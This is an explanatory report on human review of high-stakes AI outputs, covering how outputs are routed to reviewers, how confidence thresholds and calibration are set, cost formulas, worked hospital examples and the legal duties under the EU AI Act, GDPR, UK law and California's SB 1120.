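# Human review of high-stakes AI outputs: routing, matching reviewers to cases, and whether review can be reduced over time

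## What human review of AI outputs is, and what it costs

In human review of AI outputs, a person examines what an AI system has produced and then approves, changes or rejects it. Organisations use it where a wrong output can do real damage, such as when software assesses a claim for social benefits, suggests a diagnosis, screens job applicants or decides on credit. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people able to detect and address anomalies oversee high-risk systems. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) describes human review as a premise of much AI governance.

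The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), calls human oversight effective only when it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm. By that standard, a reviewer who approves every output does not provide effective oversight, however long the review takes. The effect of review therefore has to be measured separately from its cost.

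### From the model's answer to the recorded correction

Amazon Augmented AI (A2I), a commercial service that passes model outputs to human reviewers, records each step, which makes an output's path easy to follow. *Using Amazon Augmented AI for Human Review*, published by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, reports that the service closed to new customers in July 2026 but still runs for existing ones. In an example from AWS's *Amazon A2I Output Data*, an image-moderation model labels a picture "Suggestive" with a confidence score of 96.7 out of 100. A confidence score is meant to indicate how likely an output is to be right. Calibration is how closely these scores match observed accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, nine in ten of the outputs it scores at 90 are right.

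The next step is routing, which means deciding whether an output goes to a person and, if so, which one. In this example, the operator has set a threshold of 98 for the "Suggestive" label, so this picture goes to a reviewer because its score is lower. A second rule sends a picture to a reviewer when the confidence score for a swimwear label is above 98, so routing can depend on an output's content as well as the model's confidence. Operators can also have the service select outputs for review at random. A random sample drawn without regard to confidence scores is an audit sample, used to estimate the model's overall error rate. Researchers also train systems to decide when a person should answer instead, and which person, an approach called learning to defer.

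Designers have to build in a way for an automated system to escalate cases to a person. EDPS warns against assuming that a system will otherwise hand over the cases it cannot handle, since it may continue even when it registers high uncertainty. In EDPS's example, a welfare system that finds a conflict between income records and the income a claimant declared should alert an official and, if necessary, hand over the case.

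The reviewer then approves, changes or rejects the output. In review before release, the output has no effect until the reviewer decides. In review after release, it has already taken effect, and the reviewer can only limit or undo the damage. For this reason, EDPS considers the moment before an output takes effect the most consequential one. In both cases, a reviewer who can see the machine's answer may show automation bias, the tendency to accept that answer despite contrary evidence.

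Each review leaves a record. In the Amazon service, it contains the original request, the model's full response, the rule that triggered the review, the reviewer's answer and an identifier for the reviewer. It can also include the working time. In one sample, a reviewer submitted a task 43 seconds after accepting it, and the service counted 40.5 of those seconds as active work. A correction is a recorded change to an output or a recorded rejection of it. Counting corrections takes some care because, for image moderation, the service stores only positive answers. When a reviewer selects "No content", the rejection appears in the file only as a missing answer.

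### The expectation that review will shrink

Reviewers' corrections seem to provide training data at no extra cost. Northeastern University's *Learning from Accountants* (2026), a post about software that assigns invoices to accounts, describes the common expectation that the system learns from each human decision and that the share of invoices needing significant human intervention "should shrink" over time. The post's author works with PredictAP, a vendor of such software that retrains its models daily on customers' corrections. Other suppliers build similar feedback loops. Microsoft's *Continuously improve your model (preview)* describes how a customer saves selected documents to a feedback store and later adds them to a model's training data.

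This expectation assumes that corrections improve the system and that a better system needs less review. Both claims are plausible, but a drop in the amount of review confirms neither. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) presents a theoretical model of a worker who weighs time spent checking against the harm from a missed error. As the AI improves, the worker checks faster but lets errors through at the same rate, until the AI is good enough that checking is no longer worth the time. Real reviewers may behave differently, but the result is a good reason not to treat saved time as evidence of quality.

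### Two formulas

Start with the cost in working time. The review share is the fraction of outputs that a person examines, and the review load is the reviewers' total working time:

Review load = number of outputs × review share × time per review

Naito divides the time per review into three parts: identifying the kind of statement (a fact, an inference, an opinion), judging it by the standard for that kind, and acting on the verdict, for example by drafting a reasoned rejection. Greater AI accuracy mainly reduces the time spent judging. Naito offers this as theory, without measurements, but it is a good reason not to assume that time per review falls in proportion to the error rate.

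The amount of review is also limited by the hours reviewers have. When there is more to review than those hours allow, some outputs go unreviewed or each review becomes less thorough. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that the same is true in programming, where review capacity does not grow just because AI agents can produce more code.

The second formula counts escaped errors, which are wrong outputs that take effect because nobody reviewed them or because the reviewer missed the error. When review happens after release, an escaped error is a wrong output that stays in effect for either reason.

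Escaped errors = wrong outputs not reviewed + wrong outputs reviewed but missed

The two terms call for different remedies. Better routing reduces the number of wrong outputs that nobody reviews, while the number that reviewers miss depends on the catch rate, the fraction of wrong outputs sent to them that they detect. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), on assurance for AI in public services, argues that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, and that appointing competent people is not enough. The formula omits errors that reviewers introduce into correct outputs. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) says that a practical cost model may have to include errors introduced during review.

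Errors that reviewers miss also take working time to repair, and the review load does not include that time. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team whose missed errors come back as repair work. In its example, a task takes an hour by hand. With AI it takes half an hour of review, but 15% of the drafts return later for repair, which raises the average to 51 minutes and cuts the saving from 30 minutes to 9. Because the repairs are rare and long, they also delay the tasks queued behind them, and at low and moderate workloads the average task waits longer than it would without AI. The example uses chosen numbers in a queueing model, but estimates of the time a review process takes should still include repairs.

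### A worked example

Suppose an organisation's AI system produces 10,000 outputs a week, of which 400 are wrong. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Routing sends 3,000 outputs to reviewers, including 300 of the wrong ones, and the reviewers catch 80% of those, or 240. That leaves 160 errors uncaught, 100 that nobody reviewed and 60 that reviewers missed. At five minutes each, the reviews take 250 hours a week, which is a little over six people working forty hours each.

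Later, the system produces twice as many outputs at half the error rate, and the organisation has cut the share it reviews from 30% to 10%.

| | Earlier week | Later week |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Wrong outputs | 400 (4%) | 400 (2%) |
| Outputs reviewed | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Wrong outputs among those reviewed | 300 | 240 |
| Catch rate | 80% | 60% |
| Errors caught | 240 | 144 |
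| Errors escaped | 160 | 256 |
| Escaped errors as a share of all outputs | 1.6% | 1.28% |
| Share of all errors that review stops | 60% | 36% |
| Review load | 250 hours | about 167 hours |

In the later week, 96 more errors take effect than in the earlier one. A manager could still present the later week as a success, because the review load is down by a third while output has doubled, and a smaller percentage of outputs goes out wrong. Making sense of the two weeks requires asking separately whether the load fell, whether the outputs improved, and whether oversight held up.

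The review load fell between the two weeks, and the model's error rate fell from 4% to 2%. But review became less effective, stopping 36% of errors instead of 60%. Routing now sends reviewers 60% of the wrong outputs, down from 75%, and reviewers catch 60% of the errors they see, down from 80%. Multiplying the two figures gives the share that review stops: 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60 in the earlier week and 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36 in the later one. The share of outputs with an uncaught error still fell, from 1.6% to 1.28%, because the model made fewer errors. If review had still stopped 60% of errors, only 160 would have escaped in the later week, or 0.8% of outputs.

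Whether the rate or the count of escaped errors matters more depends on whom the errors affect. A person whose case is one of the 20,000 faces a slightly smaller risk than before, but an institution that must answer for every serious failure has more of them. Naito argues that where errors do severe or irreversible harm, the absolute number determines what is tolerable, and that failures increase whenever volume grows faster than the error rate falls. In the example, the growth in volume and the fall in the error rate cancel out, so the number of wrong outputs stays at 400 and the whole increase in escaped errors comes from weaker review.

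Lijo proposes judging whether such a saving is worthwhile by a break-even cost, the time saved divided by the extra errors let through. The lighter review should be compared with the old way of reviewing applied to the new volume. If reviewers still saw 30% of outputs, including 75% of the wrong ones, and still caught 80% of those errors, they would spend 500 hours and let 160 errors escape. The lighter review saves 333 of those hours and lets 96 more errors through, which is about three and a half hours saved per extra error. If an escaped error takes less time than that to put right, the organisation benefits from the lighter review. That may well be true of a mistyped invoice, but it's hard to believe of a wrongly refused benefit or a missed tumour, where some of the harm can't be measured in hours.

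In practice, the organisation normally would not know the figure of 400, because it sees only the errors its reviewers catch. Those fell from 240 to 144, and from 8% to 7.2% of reviewed outputs. Both declines look like improvement, and neither shows the loss of oversight. Ordinary review data have what statisticians call selective labels, meaning that the right answer is known only for the cases someone chose to check.

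*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports on a software company where the share of changes with a written human comment in review fell from about 39% to 21%, while the rate at which engineers reversed merged changes stayed about flat. The paper treats the steady reversal rate as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but adds that such measures miss many defects. The finding also leaves open whether the remaining review would stop a bad change.

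### How a review share can fall

A falling review share has several possible causes, and only some of them are good news.

The system may make fewer errors. If its confidence scores reflect the improvement, more outputs clear the same threshold and fewer go to human reviewers. This is how people commonly expect review to decrease over time.

The scores may also get better at identifying errors, even if the model makes as many as before. In the earlier week of the example, reviewers had to check 3,000 outputs to see 300 errors. If better scores let them see the same 300 by checking only 1,500 outputs, their workload would halve, and at the same catch rate they would miss no more errors than before.

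Somebody can also loosen the threshold. AWS tells its customers that they can adjust thresholds at any time to balance accuracy against cost. Lowering the threshold normally sends fewer outputs to people, and never more, whether or not the model has improved. Reviewers can also reduce the number of outputs checked without a decision by management. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer with a long queue rationally limits checks to riskier drafts and spends less time on each. Volume, review share and time per review therefore depend on one another, although the load formula multiplies them as if they were independent.

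Finally, the organisation may narrow its definition of what needs review, for example by exempting a category of cases that policy used to send to a person. A change in the opposite direction at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) shows how strongly such rules affect the figures. BLS uses a model to turn written reports of workplace injuries into standard codes. In an example from Measure's *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, a report of a sanitation worker who slipped on a wet gym floor and fractured an arm is given five codes, including "janitor", "fracture" and "floor". The model assigned about 85% of all codes for 2019. For 2020, BLS sent every case that mentioned "covid" or "corona" to human coders, because such cases were new and numerous, and the model's share dropped. BLS then added COVID cases to the training data, and the share reached about 92% for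 2021 and 2022. By then BLS had also switched to a newer type of model, so the rise from 85% to 92% cannot be credited to the human-coded cases alone.

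## Deciding which outputs a person must review, and when

The BLS rule sent COVID cases to human coders regardless of the model's confidence. An organisation needs rules like this before it sets any confidence threshold, because a confidence score doesn't measure how a wrong output would affect someone.

### Sorting outputs by what they could do

Sorting starts with the type of content, which may be a reminder, a summary, a recommendation or a decision. Sensitivity depends on how much harm an error would do, whether anyone could undo it, whether the output contains personal data, and whether the people affected are ill, very young or otherwise less able to notice a mistake and complain. The domain, such as medicine or credit, determines which expert could judge the output and which laws apply. For example, a summary of a tenancy agreement is routine in a letting agent's newsletter but sensitive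 in an eviction case.

The harm an error would do has to be considered before the model's confidence score. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a well-calibrated model scores an appointment reminder at 0.90 and a recommended dose at 0.99, and that a wrong dose does a thousand times as much harm as a wrong reminder. The dose is less likely to be wrong, but its expected harm is 100 times as high.

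Expected harm = probability of error × harm if wrong

Expected harm is the probability of an error multiplied by the harm the error would cause. For the reminder it is 0.10 × 1 = 0.1, and for the dose it is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. A single confidence threshold of 0.95 would send the reminder, at 0.90, to a person and release the dose, at 0.99, without review. Separate thresholds for reminders and doses could correct this, but the organisation must first identify which outputs are reminders and which are doses.

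Fixed rules are also easy to check. An auditor can find out with one database query whether every refusal last month went to a doctor. But fixed rules send reviewers many outputs that are plainly fine, and a rule that matches particular words misses cases that use others. The BLS rule, which matched "covid" and "corona", would have missed a report that mentioned only "the virus".

When deciding whether a person must review an output, how it will be used matters more than the technology behind it. The EU AI Act places its strictest duties on systems it classes as high-risk, and the European Commission has published examples of uses that do and don't qualify. A chatbot that answers an official's legal questions about a particular person's application for care benefits is high-risk, but one that only supplies facts from the file, such as the applicant's age, qualifies for an exception as long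 as the official reviews the information.

In one of the Commission's examples, software that only recommends which official should assess a benefit application is not high-risk. In another, software that flags applications for further investigation is high-risk, even though a person then takes over, because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. So an organisation that automates its routing may have to treat the routing decision itself as a high-stakes output.

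### Before release, after release, by sample or not at all

Only review before release can prevent the harm altogether, but it takes expert time for every output and makes everyone wait for the reviewer, which is sometimes dangerous. In another of the Commission's examples, a system listens to emergency calls in a queue and alerts the call-taker if one seems life-threatening. Holding each alert until a second person approved it would delay the calls that the system is meant to get answered sooner. It makes more sense to answer the call and review the alert afterwards.

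Review after release keeps the service fast, but it works only if the reviewer catches the error before the harm becomes permanent. Review the next morning is soon enough for a misspelt name on a letter but too late for a wrong dose that the patient takes the night before. The organisation must also be able to reach everyone who received the wrong output, some of whom will already have acted on it.

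Reviewing a random sample takes much less reviewer time than reviewing every output, but it protects far fewer people. If reviewers examine 2% of outputs and catch every error in them, about 98% of all errors remain. However, reviewers can use the sample to detect a rise in the error rate, so that somebody can fix the cause. Sampling therefore suits outputs where a single error does little harm but many errors would matter.

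Leaving outputs unreviewed is defensible when the recipient will probably notice a mistake and can easily correct it. It also frees reviewers for harder cases. But then nobody finds out when the error rate changes, so it is usually worth reviewing a small sample. An organisation can also change when it reviews a type of output as evidence comes in, as pilot programmes in the US state of Utah do in stages.

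### Four kinds of output in a hospital

Suppose a hospital group that also runs a health insurance plan uses AI for four jobs. (The volumes and times are invented.)

| Output | Number a week | Reviewer | Timing | Review share | Time per review | Weekly load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment reminders | 6,000 | Scheduling clerk | After release, random sample | 1% | 1 minute | 1 hour |
| Draft replies to patients | 2,000 | Nurse or doctor on the patient's team | Before release | 100% | 2 minutes | 67 hours |
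| Dose advice | 400 | Pharmacist or prescribing doctor | Before release | 100% | 6 minutes | 40 hours |
| Refusals of cover | 150 | Doctor competent in the treatment requested | Before release | 100% | 20 minutes | 50 hours |

A wrong reminder typically leads to a wasted journey or a phone call for the patient, and a clerk can check it against the calendar. Reminders for treatment that can't safely be delayed by a week, such as chemotherapy, should be a separate class, with a higher share of them reviewed.

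Patients may act on a reply the same day, so reviewing it after it is sent would often be too late. Some of the 2,000 replies will be about parking and some about chest pain, and a clinician has to read them all until the hospital has a tested way of separating them. This is the class of output where the share of replies reviewed could most plausibly fall later.

A person must review all dose advice, however high its confidence score, because a wrong dose can injure someone within hours and there may be no remedy. The review goes to a pharmacist or the prescriber because it requires knowing the patient's other medicines and how well their kidneys work.

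A refusal of coverage may leave a patient without treatment, and judging the refusal requires knowledge of that treatment. The health plan can keep the request open while a doctor reads the file, although a slow review also keeps the patient waiting. A wrong approval costs the plan money, but the patient still gets care, so the plan could release approvals immediately and have people review a sample afterward.

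Reviewing all four classes takes about 158 hours a week. Checking every reminder would add 99 hours, an increase of more than 60%, mostly to catch wrong dates and times.

Overall, reviewers examine 2,610 of 8,550 outputs, or 31%. If the hospital doubles the number of reminders and changes nothing else, the figure drops to 18%, although every dose and every refusal still gets the same review. The overall share can therefore fall because the mix of outputs has changed, so an organisation needs a separate figure for each class to tell whether oversight has weakened.

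### What the law requires

The hospital chose these shares, but it has limited freedom for some outputs. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use, with measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The people overseeing a system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use such systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but deployers remain free to organise their own resources.

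Neither article sets a general share of outputs that a person must review. Reviewing no outputs is difficult to reconcile with Article 14, because a deployer whose staff never examined one could hardly claim to be watching for anomalies. A deployer that reviews some outputs has to justify the share it chooses. How a regulator would test that share is uncertain. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper, discusses methods that range from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works.

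Remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, is an exception because at least two competent people must separately confirm every identification before the deployer acts on it. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law.

These duties do not apply yet. Under the 2026 amendment, published on EUR-Lex, they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The Annex III date was previously 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review, which includes medical devices among its examples of products with the later date. Dose-advice software that counts as a medical device could therefore have until August 2028. High-risk systems already in use before the relevant date must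 comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

Whether a system that refuses health cover counts as high-risk depends on its legal category. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*, a law firm's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, lists the relevant parts of Annex III: public authorities' decisions on benefits, including healthcare, and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. In the Commission's examples, software that handles health insurance claims falls outside the insurance category because checking a claim is separate from pricing a risk. A system that refuses cover would therefore be high-risk if a public body used it but might not be if a private insurer did, even though the patient loses the same treatment.

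Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment, the EU Court of Justice called this a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the person invokes it. Each person has this right, so reviewing a 10% sample would not protect the other 90%. Where Article 22 applies and no exception does, a person must review every decision.

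There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In these cases, no one has to review the decision before release, but those affected must still be able to get human intervention and contest the result. Decisions that rely on health data also require explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, along with suitable safeguards, so the contract exception alone would not cover most refusals of treatment.

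The SCHUFA case is also relevant to when a decision counts as human. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that its business partners made the decisions. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. On those facts, the EU court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision, because the lender drew strongly on it. The judges reasoned that treating the score as mere preparation would let companies circumvent Article 22 of the GDPR.

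The law may therefore treat a decision as automated even when a person takes the final step. The judges set no percentage and did not say how closely a bank employee would have to look. The case also concerned a score that one company passed to another, so the ruling may not apply to a hospital whose own doctors follow its own software. Still, a plan whose doctors uphold 99% of suggested refusals should expect a court to ask what they examined. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) warns against assuming that people are exercising judgment just because they are present.

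The UK has loosened its version of this rule. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, and treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the change, in effect since 5 February 2026, as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards. A UK organisation can now release many decisions without human review, but people can still ask for a human to intervene, so it needs reviewers for those cases.

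UK organisations have less freedom to automate decisions that use health records and other sensitive data. Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars* advises them to confirm a specific legal basis for such data and to watch for regulations defining "meaningful" human involvement, for which there is currently no numerical standard. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's public sector, calls for review that is timely, competent, and meaningful rather than token.

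California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is the most specific of these laws for the hospital's insurance plan. An insurer's AI tool may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, may make those decisions, after considering the patient's circumstances. The insurer must therefore send all such cases to a qualified reviewer. The law doesn't require the same review of approvals, so the insurer can decide how many of those to check.

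### Norwegian newsrooms that check everything

Some organisations review every output on principle. *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* (Trattner, 2026) describes how VG, Norway's largest newspaper, uses an AI model to suggest headlines, search terms and other material for the roughly 200 articles it publishes daily. A second model checks the suggestions first, and in October 2026 it rejected about one in six across all the newsrooms using the system. A journalist then checks the rest, and in some newsrooms an editor does too.

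The regional daily Bergens Tidende publishes 15 to 20 stories of its own a day and uses AI to write a short version of each. The reporter who wrote the story checks the short version, and then an editor checks it. Jan Stian Vold, the paper's development editor, estimates that the reporter's check takes between a few seconds and a couple of minutes, and the editor's another minute or two. Writing the short version by hand takes a reporter three to five minutes.

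On those estimates, checking takes the newspaper's staff a total of 15 to 80 minutes a day, compared with 45 to 100 minutes for writing by hand. Reporters clearly save time, but the total saving could be small once editors' time is included, unless editors would have checked the handwritten versions anyway.

Vold guesses that one short version in ten needs a fix, usually for clumsy grammar or a missed point, and the newspaper knows of no critical mistake it has published this way. Nobody measured any of this, and an error that both the reporter and the editor missed might have gone unnoticed. Trattner also discloses that the newspaper and VG's owner, Schibsted Media, help fund his research centre.

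The example is still useful because it shows that full review is affordable when the volume is low, the texts are short, and the reviewer already knows what the right answer looks like. A clinician replying to a familiar patient is in a similar position. A doctor reading a stranger's insurance file lacks these advantages, but the hospital has to pay for that review anyway.

### When an output gets the wrong label

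All of this depends on classifying outputs correctly. Suppose the hospital's reminder system starts adding preparation instructions, and one message tells a patient to stop taking a blood thinner five days before a procedure. That is medical advice, but the system still labels the message a reminder, so it goes to the patient without a pharmacist's review. There is a 1% chance that a clerk looks at it later, and the clerk would find no error, because clerks check only the date, time and clinic address, which are correct.

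Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30 of the 6,000 weekly reminders contain such instructions and that three of those 30 are wrong. Each week, the sample has about a 3% chance of including at least one of the three. After 26 weeks, 78 wrong instructions have gone out, and there is still a 46% chance that no reviewer has opened any of them. However good the pharmacists are at catching errors, they can't catch them in messages they never receive, and the hospital's figures for dose advice will still show 100% review.

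A sensible precaution is to classify each output by the most sensitive thing in it, and to put doubtful cases in the stricter class. The hospital could send every reminder that names a medicine to a pharmacist. If that rule caught the 30 instructions and 120 harmless mentions, review would take five hours a week, at six minutes per instruction and one minute per harmless mention. Pharmacists would also need to read some of the messages labelled routine, because a keyword rule will miss some bad medical advice and a clerk can't be expected to recognise it.

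Labels can also become wrong without any change to the software. In one of the Commission's examples, a system that identifies people who need preventive care falls outside the high-risk category for public benefits, as long as nobody uses its output to prioritise or exclude people. If a public hospital short of screening appointments starts using the system's list to decide who gets one, that condition no longer holds. Unless someone changes the label, the list will keep going out as routine correspondence.

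## Setting the confidence threshold for review

Once an organisation knows which outputs a person must always review, it can use confidence scores to choose which of the others to review. The hospital might do this for draft replies to patients, if the scores turn out to separate safe drafts from risky ones.

### Where confidence scores come from

A classifier is a model that gives a probability to each label in a fixed list and picks one. The highest probability can serve as the confidence score. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), a small model was wrong on 7.31% of 1,218 test prompts. Among the 80% of answers with the highest scores, the error rate was 2.56%. A person reviewing the other 20% would have seen 64 of the 89 errors.

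Language models write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and compute a probability for each one. An operator with access to these probabilities can combine them into a confidence score, usually as a geometric mean so that long answers don't score lower just for being long. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, did this for five open models, then changed the prompt before each answer and scored it again. The average score was 0.15 after a bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had produced the answers. An operator who rewords a prompt therefore has to set the threshold again.

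Another method is to ask the model for a confidence score. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) describes a version in which the operator shows the model the question and its own answer, and asks for a number between 0 and 100. This works even when the supplier doesn't reveal token probabilities. The operator can also put the same question to the model many times and use the share of answers that agree as the score, though this takes more computing time. A third option is to have a second model judge the first model's answer, and apply the threshold to the second model's confidence.

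### How well the scores match accuracy

Models' stated confidence is often too high. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put almost all its answers in the 90–100 confidence band. Its stated confidence was about 98%, but it was correct about 82% of the time. A threshold of 90 would have released nearly all its answers without review. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) gave a version of the same model 100 open mathematical conjectures. Its average stated chance of success was 61.7%, but it resolved 10.3%. It still tended to give higher chances to the problems it went on to solve, so the scores had some value for ranking.

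A model's stated confidence can be too low, which wastes reviewers' time on correct answers, or too high, which lets errors through. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested whether models could name the author of a text. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was right slightly more often than it predicted, and only 0.4% of its answers were wrong at a stated confidence of 80% or more, compared with 3.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stated an average confidence of 43% but was right only 5% of the time.

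*ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 questions and found that newer models are not necessarily better calibrated. Calibration also depends on the task. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), the older GPT-5.2 was almost perfectly calibrated at the highest confidence level, but a high-confidence threshold would have been unsafe for most of the models tested.

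Agreement between repeated answers has a different weakness, because a model can repeat the same mistake. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested this by putting each question to a model 50 times. GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of graduate-level science questions, and that answer was wrong on 48% of those questions. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but about as accurate.

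AI judges are also prone to overconfidence, according to *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). Again, how much this matters depends on the task. When the judge in *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) was at least 90% confident, it was wrong 2.1% of the time on one set of comparisons and 6.5% on another.

### Checking the scores on labelled cases

Because results vary this much, an organisation has to test the scores on its own work. It draws a random sample of outputs from one class, including those with high scores, and has an expert decide whether each is right. It then groups the outputs by score and compares each group's average score with the share that were right. The example below uses invented numbers for 1,000 outputs.

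| Score | Outputs | Average score | Right | Wrong | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 to 1.00 | 600 | 0.98 | 564 | 36 | 94% | 4 points |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | 250 | 0.88 | 205 | 45 | 82% | 6 points |
| Below 0.80 | 150 | 0.65 | 90 | 60 | 60% | 5 points |

The expected calibration error, which is the average gap weighted by the number of outputs, is about 4.7 points. This average doesn't show the most important figure here, the error rate in the top group. That rate should be 2%, but the observed rate is 6%, three times as high. With 600 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 8%.

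Confidence scores can be well calibrated and still not help reviewers choose which outputs to check. A model that is right 90% of the time and gives every output a score of 0.90 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores give no reason to check one output before another. A second measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 if the scores separate right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, and 1 if every right answer scores higher than every wrong one.

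The scores must also describe the output that the organisation releases. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* warns that a score that is well calibrated for a token may not be well calibrated for a document. If a form has ten fields, each with a 99% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the whole form has about a 90% chance of being right.

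### When a review is worth its cost

With a reliable estimate of the chance of error, the organisation can work out whether a review is worth paying for. Without review, the cost of an output is its expected harm, measured in money. With review, the organisation pays for the review and still bears the cost of any error the reviewer misses:

Cost without review = chance of error × cost of an error

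Cost with review = review cost + chance of error × (1 − catch rate) × cost of an error

Review is cheaper when the second amount is smaller than the first, which gives the rule:

Review if chance of error > review cost ÷ (catch rate × cost of an error)

Suppose a review costs $10, an error costs $1,000 and reviewers catch 80% of errors. Review then saves more than it costs when the probability of error is above 10 ÷ (0.8 × 1,000), or 1.25%, so an output needs a confidence score of at least 0.9875 to go out unreviewed.

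The rule depends on accurate probabilities. In the top group in the table, which includes outputs scored 0.99, 6% of outputs were wrong. At that rate, a $10 review prevents an expected $48 of harm. The rule would still release an output scored 0.99 without review, because the score implies only a 1% chance of error.

If reviewers catch only 50% of errors, the threshold for review rises to a 2% chance of error, so weaker reviewers lead to less review. For example, an output with a 1.5% chance of error has an expected cost of $15 without review, $13 with a reviewer who catches 80% of errors, and $17.50 with one who catches 50%. Under the rule, this output is reviewed at the 80% catch rate but not at 50%, even though its chance of error is the same.

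Overloading reviewers has a similar effect. In Bartolucci and Vivo's queueing model, a draft must be riskier to deserve review when reviewers' time is scarcer, and can be less risky when review is more effective. More drafts therefore go unchecked when the queue is long.

The arithmetic is sound, since reviews that find little aren't worth paying for, but the catch rate can be raised. For an output with a 2% chance of error, raising the catch rate from 50% to 80% prevents another $6 of expected harm. An organisation that can do this for less than $6 per review, for example by choosing better-qualified reviewers, should do so before it cuts the number of reviews.

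### Accept, review or reject

When the question has a yes-or-no answer, such as whether two records describe the same customer, the score is the probability that the answer is yes, and an organisation can set two thresholds. The system accepts cases above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one, and sends the rest to a person.

Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, simulated this policy on 10,000 cases with 900 pairs of thresholds and three distributions of scores. They measured results by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of "yes" decisions that are right with the share of true "yes" cases that the system finds. When the scores clustered evenly near 0 and 1, the best F1 with 20% of cases under review was about 0.93. Reviewing more cases raised F1 further, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

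Each additional review tends to correct fewer errors because the most doubtful cases are reviewed first. If the scores are calibrated and reviewers never make mistakes, reviewing a case scored 0.50 corrects an error half the time, compared with one time in ten at 0.90 and one time in a hundred at 0.99. Muric and Minton don't name a single point at which review stops being worthwhile, because that depends on the consequences of errors.

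The cost rule sets separate thresholds for automatic rejection and automatic acceptance. Suppose a wrong rejection costs $1,000 and a wrong acceptance costs $100, while a review still costs $10 and catches 80% of errors. The system should reject automatically when the probability of yes is below 1.25%, accept automatically when it is above 87.5%, and send everything in between to reviewers. Some organisations, such as insurers that California's SB 1120 bars from automating refusals, can use only the upper threshold.

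Muric and Minton also applied their method to a real record-matching system and estimated an F1 above 0.985 with fewer than 3% of cases under review. They didn't know the right answers for these cases, so they calculated F1 from the model's scores, assuming the scores were calibrated. An overconfident model would also get a high F1 estimate, because its scores lie close to 0 and 1 whether or not it is right. The result shows that the method runs on real data, but not that reviewing 3% of cases is enough.

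### Choosing a threshold with a limit on errors

An organisation may prefer to start from the error rate it can tolerate. Conformal risk control is a statistical method for finding a threshold that keeps the expected rate of unreviewed errors below a chosen limit. *CORA* (2026) uses it to decide which actions an AI agent may take on a phone without asking the user. For review of outputs, it works as follows.

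1. Choose the largest acceptable share of outputs that are both wrong and released without review, such as 1%.
2. Draw a random set of outputs, say 999, and have experts establish which are wrong.
3. For each possible threshold, count the wrong outputs that score high enough for release.
4. Add one to that count and divide by the number of labelled outputs plus one.
5. Use the lowest threshold at which the result is still within the limit.

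With 999 labelled outputs and a limit of 1%, the threshold can let through at most nine errors, because (9 + 1) ÷ 1,000 is 1%. Adding 1 counts the next, unseen output as if it were a released error, which makes the estimate cautious. With fewer than 99 labelled outputs, no threshold can meet a 1% limit, even if the experts find no errors.

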